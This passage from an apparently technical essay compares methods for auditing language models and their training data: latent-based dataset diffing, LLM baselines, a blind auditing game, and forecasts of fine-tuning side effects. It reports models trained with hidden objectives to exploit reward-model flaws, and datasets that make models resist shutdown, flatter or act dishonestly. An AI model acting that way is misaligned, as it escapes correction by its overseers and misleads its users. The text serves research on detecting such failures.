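Hypotheses from the latents showed larger differences on average than those from either baseline. More of them also passed an LLM judge's check when the team compared one model with nine others, but about the same share passed when it compared only two sets of answers. The methods also found different things. In GPT-OSS-120B's answers, the latents found garbled characters, which were about 35 percentage points more common than in any other model. The language model found "TL;DR" summaries, with a difference of about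 17 points. Neither finding appears among the other method's accepted hypotheses.

On data with known differences, the latents had no clear advantage over prompting GPT-5. Jiang and colleagues gave it both datasets and asked for the main difference in one sentence. GPT-5 scored 0.90 for film genres and 0.78 for tones, compared with 0.75 and 0.80 for the latents.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved both approaches and compared them again. In their version of the baseline, a language model lists differences for each pair of answers, a program clusters them, and the model summarises each cluster. They keep a cluster only if at least 65% of its differences point to the same model. They also changed the search over latents so that the reader model receives the prompt along with the answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you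 should do it" depends on whether the question was about hurting a friend or helping one.

They generated hypotheses from 1,000 WildChat prompts and tested them on 500 others. For each hypothesis, they measured its frequency f, the share of prompts on which either answer shows the behaviour more strongly, and its accuracy acc, the share of those cases in which it names the right model. The measure that Jiang and colleagues used combines the two, roughly as

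difference = f · (2·acc − 1).

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt and is right 55% of the time. This equivalence matters for triggers, which tend to be rare but reliable. A perfectly accurate difference on 0.5% of prompts would score 0.005, below the one-percentage-point cutoff that Jiang and colleagues used for a valid hypothesis.

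By the new measures, the two approaches were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses were similarly frequent and interesting. The language model's were consistently more abstract. The team ran three comparisons:

| Models compared | Found by both methods | Found only by one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Language model: much shorter answers |
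| Gemma before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter, less detailed answers | Language model: invented facts |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables in the newer version | Latents: an explicit finding of more mathematical notation |

Qwen's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, but the latents did not show this, probably because binary embeddings record which concepts occur in a text, and no single token shows that an answer is short. An auditor who uses latents should also compare simple statistics such as length.

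Neither method found the assumption about the user's gender. Kempf and colleagues investigated and found that the model never stated the assumption in its answers and that few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to. No search of texts can find an assumption that leaves no trace in them. This limit affects outputs more than training data, because a dataset that teaches such an assumption has to contain some trace of it, although the trace may be too subtle for either method.

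The language model generated the hypothesis that the newer Gemini "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The latents pointed to the vertical bar and the hyphen, the characters that draw a table in plain text. A search for that pattern confirmed the difference, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older one's. An auditor can immediately turn a character or phrase into an exact text search, which is an advantage of the low level of abstraction that Kempf and colleagues treat as a potential weakness.

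These results weaken the claim that autoencoders have a special advantage at finding unknown concepts. They don't refute it, because diffing is an easy version of the task, in which the language model sees two answers to the same prompt side by side. In a correlation search, the relevant texts are scattered among thousands of others, and the language model did not reliably find planted correlations. It also missed the phrase "I hope it is correct" in Tulu-3's data.

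The language model's proposals for Tulu-3 were mostly what a developer would expect, such as requests for JSON followed by JSON. However, one of the 20 proposals that Jiang and colleagues published links calculus problems to solutions that use sympy. Tulu-3 learned to imitate these solutions, which made it less accurate. The language model therefore missed a harmless oddity but came close to finding a harmful one, though that proposal looks too ordinary to investigate.

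### What the cost figures cover

Jiang and colleagues report that generating hypotheses with language models alone costs two to eight times as much as generating them with latents. The table gives their token counts, in millions, for dataset diffing.

| Comparison | Latents: reader model | Latents: Gemini | Latents: total | Language model with summaries | Language model with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
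| Three models, each against nine others | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini with and without an added system prompt | 6.3 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is largest when many models are compared, because the reader model processes each answer once and the auditor can reuse the result. The baselines have to process the answers again for every new comparison. For a single comparison of two datasets, the saving is only about a factor of two.

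The totals add tokens from Llama 3.3 70B to tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash as if they cost the same. The saving over the baseline with summaries would disappear if a Llama token cost 2.3 times as much as a Gemini token in the comparison of system prompts, or about ten times as much in the comparison of many models. However, the reader model only reads text, while the baselines also generate long lists of differences, and providers usually charge more for generated text than for input.

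The comparison also depends on the design of the baseline. In an earlier post about the project, lead authors Nick and Lily reported that the language model used 3.3 million tokens to compare LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B, about twice the figure in the later paper. The latent-based method used 0.7 million in both versions, so the language model's reported token use fell from nearly five times that of the latent-based method to about twice.

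None of these figures applies to correlation search, where the language model and the reader model each process every text once, in batches, so embeddings don't avoid any repeated processing. The search over latents also produces a long list of pairs for the auditor to inspect, and that time could easily cost more than the tokens. Reusing the embeddings would still save money if the auditor also wanted to diff parts of the dataset or retrieve texts by property.

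### A blind auditing game

In practice, auditors can switch between methods as they learn more. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective.

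The result supports giving auditors access to training data, but it can't show how much the autoencoders contributed. The winning teams had both the weights and the data, and with only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also matter. The data was also unusually helpful because it included invented documents that openly described the flaws, so a team with a good clue could find the explanation by searching. Training data contains no such description of an accidental association, such as the one between numbered maths problems and a closing phrase.

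### A worked audit

Tulu-3's SFT data can show how an auditor might divide the work between the two kinds of search.

1. An open search over latents leads the auditor to the sentence "I hope it is correct" and suggests that numbered parts and a character in the prompt go with it.
2. A text search counts the sentence in all 939,344 responses. A similarity search for it can reveal variants, such as "I hope this is correct", to add to the count.
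3. A text pattern finds every prompt with the "1.", "2." layout, and the auditor calculates how often the sentence follows.
4. A language model marks a few hundred prompts for the presence of a character, which has no fixed wording. The auditor trains a probe on these labels and runs it on the remaining prompts.

By Murray and colleagues' counts, the sentence appears in at least 10.6% of all responses and in 93% of responses to prompts with the layout, so the difference is at most about 82 percentage points.

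The count of characters needs a correction because the probe makes mistakes. If it marks a share q of all prompts, detects a share t of the real cases and wrongly marks a share e of the others, the true share is

p = (q − e) / (t − e).

The auditor can estimate t and e from labelled prompts that the probe did not train on. Suppose t is 0.90 and e is 0.05. If the probe marks 30% of prompts, the true share is about 29%, so the correction is small. But if it marks 6%, the true share is only about 1.2%, and more than four in five of the marked prompts contain no character. For a rare feature, the auditor should therefore have a language model check each marked prompt before relying on the list.

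The auditor can then look for prompts with a character but no numbered parts, and prompts with numbered parts but no character. If the sentence is common in only one of these groups, the data favours one of the rules. If either group is nearly empty, only tests on the trained model can tell the two rules apart.

A sample is enough for some counts. For example, a language model could estimate how often the sentence follows the numbered layout by checking 500 random examples with that layout. If the true share is 93%, the estimate would usually fall within about two percentage points of it. But a developer who wants to correct the data needs the complete list of examples.

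## Predicting side effects from data alone

Tulu-3's closing phrase occurs word for word in its training data, so an auditor can find it by counting. But training can also change a model's behaviour on topics that the data doesn't cover. The data contains no examples of that behaviour, so no feature of the prompts is correlated with it.

An auditor who has only the data must predict such a side effect instead of looking it up. Language models that read the data can do this better than chance, and so can some methods based on a model's activations, but mostly when someone has already named the behaviour to check for.

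### Insecure code and number sequences

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, such as the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on insecure code. An auditor who found the security flaws would expect the model to write more flawed code, but would have no reason from the texts to expect bad behaviour elsewhere. One explanation is that the model learns the general character of an assistant that would write such code. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, list this as one of several competing theories and note that there have been too few known cases to test them.

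Subliminal learning is even harder to predict, because an auditor reading the data would see no flaw in it. For example, a teacher model that prefers pandas writes sequences of numbers that never mention animals, and a student model trained on those sequences comes to prefer pandas too.

In other cases, people can read the clues, but each one is harmless on its own. In a mid-2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the researcher Owain Evans discusses a model trained on facts such as a person's favourite soup or composer. The facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and after training the model identified as him. Checking the examples one by one would not have prevented this.

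Such effects also occur in commercial models. Ye and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

### How well people and language models predict side effects

To get more cases, Ye and colleagues generated 6,575 datasets of about 150 prompts and responses each. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on any one of them makes one of eight behaviours more common. The behaviours include resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving, reacting emotionally to hostile users and preferring academic careers. The prompts in one dataset are everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it answers criticism with repetitive apologies. The effects are often modest, and some don't recur when the team repeats the training.

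The team measures how surprising each effect is by asking language models to predict it. In the open-ended version, one model reads the data and lists four possible side effects. A judge gives each guess k a score m_k for how closely it matches the target behaviour, and the surprise is

S_open = 1 − max(m₁, m₂, m₃, m₄).

In the multiple-choice version, three models each pick one behaviour from a list that includes the target, and S_choice is the share of models that pick wrongly. All three picked wrongly for 20% of the collection, although they were told that one of the listed behaviours would occur. In the open-ended version, none of the four guesses matched the target behaviour for 19% of the collection.

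Both measures overstate how surprising the datasets are, because most of the datasets induce several behaviours but only the target counts as a correct answer. For example, a dataset aimed at a nineteenth-century persona might also make the model trained on it resist shutdown. A model that predicts resistance to shutdown would then be right about the outcome but get no credit. Ye and colleagues estimate from a sample that this inflates the scores modestly. Correcting every score would require testing every trained model for all eight behaviours.

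They also asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 datasets, eight for each behaviour. Four failed an attention check, and the other 21 made 168 predictions. The team had planned to count only the target behaviour as correct, but changed the rule after finding that many datasets have several effects. The table shows the results under both rules.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
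|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset induces | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The 86% overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol did. When the model missed the target, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induce. Someone who gave that answer every time without reading the texts would have been right for more datasets than the researchers were. The 57% is better evidence that the model got information from the texts, because each behaviour was the target of only one dataset in eight, so giving the same answer every time could score no more than 12.5%.

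The researchers' 21% amounts to about 35 correct answers, where guessing would have given 21. This is probably more than luck, but it is too little to rely on in an audit. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and saw ten examples unless they asked for more, so a careful professional might do better. But they also knew that the dataset had a side effect and that it was on a list of eight, which an auditor of real data would not know.

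People and language models tended to find the same datasets difficult. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers beat chance by 24 points at one end of the surprise scale and by 5 points at the other. The paper reports the 24-point margin for the most surprising datasets, but it also reports that accuracy fell as surprise rose, so the two labels are probably swapped.

Predicting an effect from the data alone makes sense only if the effect doesn't depend too much on the model. Overall, 72% of the datasets also raised the target behaviour in each of five other models. This share was 84% for datasets whose effect the multiple-choice auditors had predicted and 53% for datasets whose effect every auditor had missed. The most surprising effects therefore seem to depend more on which model is trained.

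The paper's main results cover predictions by people and by language models that read the texts, but not by any method based on embeddings. An auditor could test such a method on the collection by comparing each dataset's latents with those of ordinary post-training data, showing a language model only the latents that differ most, and checking whether it beats the 57% that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved by reading the texts.

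### Forecasting whether a named failure will occur

Choosing from a list that contains the right answer is easier than deciding whether anything will go wrong. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the harder task in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some harmless and some with deliberate flaws, and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The forecaster receives a model, a dataset and a named failure, and estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure clearly more common. The benchmark has more than 5,000 of these forecasting questions, and the failure did become clearly more common in about 22% of those in the test set.

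Leading language models did poorly when they read 100 training examples and gave a probability. Their AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. A logistic regression on four numbers reached 0.801:

- how often the failure had occurred in earlier fine-tuning runs
- a language model's rating of how coherently the data pushes towards this failure
- the highest such rating for any of the failures, as a measure of a general push towards misbehaviour
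- how often the original model already fails in this way.

The regression relied almost entirely on the more general of the two ratings. This fits emergent misalignment, in which data that is bad in one respect can make a model worse in others. An auditor may therefore learn more from asking how corrupt the data is overall than from looking for a close match with the feared behaviour.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an AUC of 0.785 when given the same four numbers, although its probabilities were less accurate. Much of what it had lacked was therefore information, including the results of earlier runs, which it could not get from reading a new dataset.

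The method does not cover failures that nobody has named. Chen and colleagues suggest that the general rating might help flag them but leave this for future work. They also used the ratings to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations. This mostly reduced bad answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was too small to distinguish from noise.

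### Simulating training with average activations

The Data2Behavior method uses activations instead of a reader's judgement. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) start with the model that a developer plans to fine-tune and run it on the training examples. At each layer, they take the activation h_i at the last token of example i and average over all n examples:

h = (1/n) Σ_i h_i.

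They then ask the same model, without training it, a question such as "What is your favourite animal?" and add the average to its activations a as it answers:

a′ = a + αh.

The constant α sets the strength of the push. If the push makes the model name pandas more often, the method predicts that fine-tuning on the data will too.

People and language models had screened the test data for any connection with the bias, and a keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found none. The paper gives no single accuracy figure, but the table compares its predictions for Qwen3-14B with the actual results. Each number is the percentage of answers that name the preferred thing.

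| Named preference | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. For Reagan the direction is right, but the predicted preference was moderate and the actual one was nearly certain. For New York the direction is wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered the preference for New York even further, to 0.8%, so the biased examples may have pushed the model slightly towards New York while fine-tuning in general pushed it strongly away. Adding an average to the activations doesn't capture the general effect of fine-tuning.

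The predictions were also close partly because Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. An auditor who didn't know the outcome could not choose α this way. With four examples from the Reagan data, the prediction was 15.6% at α = 1, 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the model's answers became nonsense. The method can therefore suggest the direction of a side effect, but the predicted size is unreliable.

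A test with code gives another reason for caution. Training on insecure code raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 45.40%, and the method predicted 44.85%. However, training on secure code raised the rate to 47.85%, and the method predicted 45.05%. The method correctly predicted an increase in both cases, but because secure code also raised the rate, this doesn't show that the method detected what is wrong with insecure code.

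The prediction takes about 20% of the GPU time needed for fine-tuning. For pandas, it took 449 seconds on one GPU, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning, saving about 35 minutes. At that scale, a developer could just train the model and test it, which would also have revealed the result for New York. The time saved would matter more for large models or for comparing many candidate datasets.

An auditor has to name the behaviour before testing for it, because the average has no readable labels and a question about animals gives no information about politicians. The auditor could ask thousands of questions, but would still have to think of them. The method also needs access to activations, which outside auditors don't have for most commercial models.

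Rare examples are also a problem. Every example in the biased datasets came from a biased source. If only 1% had, they would have contributed about a hundredth as much to the average, and raising α enough to compensate would have ruined the answers. Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder but have not tested it.

### Predicting value changes in OLMo 3

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) makes predictions about 265 values at once, such as "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". To measure them, the researchers used about 44,000 requests that each set two values against each other. A language model judged how far each answer favoured either value, and the researchers combined these judgments into a score for each value. In OLMo 3 7B, safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Goodfire inspected the concepts in the same preference data before training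 and found a related problem in pairs that reward harmful compliance.

To predict the changes, the researchers calculate a difference d_i for each training example. For DPO, it is the same difference between preferred and rejected responses that Xiao and Aranguri used. For SFT, it is the difference between the response in the data and the model's own, as in Projection Difference. They also derive a direction u_v for each value from answers that express it. The predicted change for value v is then

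Δ_v = u_v · (1/n) Σ_i d_i.

Only the ranking of these numbers is meaningful, because the directions share a general component that almost any dataset would match. The researchers also tried gradients and dense text embeddings instead of activations. They compared the predicted and actual rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

Sun, Conmy and Engels report a correlation of 0.741 for DPO in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short version of the study. But they found that most of the change came from OLMo refusing fewer requests. Many values are tied to refusing. For example, an answer that strongly favours "intellectual property rights" is often a refusal. When a model refuses less, all these values fall together, so a method that detects only this shift can rank many of them correctly. Sun and colleagues think their method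 probably did this.

The longer study used new requests and model answers that avoid refusals to try to remove this confounder. This weakened the relationship between the value changes and refusal but did not eliminate it. The values probably share a broader tendency towards caution, so 265 values provide far fewer than 265 independent tests. The study calls its overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

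Text embeddings predicted side effects better than activations for SFT, but worse for DPO. The exception among the SFT datasets was a set of buggy code that lowered some safety-related values. Text embeddings could not predict this because the prompts looked like ordinary programming tasks, whereas activations gave a moderate correlation. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that knowing what texts are about is not always enough to predict what a model will learn from them.

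The method also failed on a preference dataset meant to teach harmlessness. The preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make the model safer, but the model became less safe. Even the preferred responses were much less safe than what the model would have written. Comparing the two responses in each pair, as dataset diffing does, would have led an auditor to the same wrong prediction.

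### What a search for feature pairs could reveal

A search for readable feature pairs can reveal side effects that the training examples demonstrate, even if the consequences don't appear in the data. For example, the search can find the link between LaTeX and sympy in Tulu-3's data. The data doesn't show the model getting answers wrong, but an auditor who finds the link and knows that the model can't run Python could predict that it would.

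With insecure code, the search could at most reveal the cause. Even that depends on what else the data contains. If every response has a security flaw, the probability of the flaw is 1, and for any prompt feature i,

PMI(i, flaw) = ln [ P(i) / (P(i) · 1) ] = 0.

The flaw then doesn't correlate with anything, so the auditor would need to diff the dataset against ordinary code. This works only if the autoencoder has a latent for insecure code. To predict broad misbehaviour from the flaw, the auditor also needs to know what similar data did to other models, which is the kind of information Chen and colleagues' forecaster uses. An open search could supply patterns for such a forecaster to assess, though this combination is untested.

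The search would probably miss facts about a dictator's tastes, because each fact may occur in only a few examples and no pair of features has to recur. The examples share only the person they describe. If the reader model recognised him, a latent for him might be active across the dataset and show up in diffing. Diffing seems more likely to find a shared latent for outdated bird names, which Ye and colleagues cite as another dataset that gives a model a nineteenth-century persona, because each old-fashioned name is better evidence of a period than a single favourite soup is of a particular person.

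Subliminal learning is the least promising case, although activations can contain some trace of the preference. When Wang and colleagues converted activations into word probabilities, activations from later parts of the biased texts gave "New York City" a higher probability than activations from ordinary texts did. But a slight rise in probability may not activate any latent, and an embedding that records only whether each latent is present would then miss it. An average of dense activations would keep the trace, but the auditor would have no label to read.

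Some effects depend on the model as much as on the data, as with the harmlessness dataset and the preference for New York. For these, an auditor needs at least the original model, and training a small model on the data as a trial may be more informative than analyzing the texts further. Of the datasets that changed Qwen3-1.7B, 82% had the same effect on a version about eight times as large. However, Ye and colleagues chose these datasets because they affected the small model, so this figure doesn't show how many of a large model's side effects a small trial would miss.
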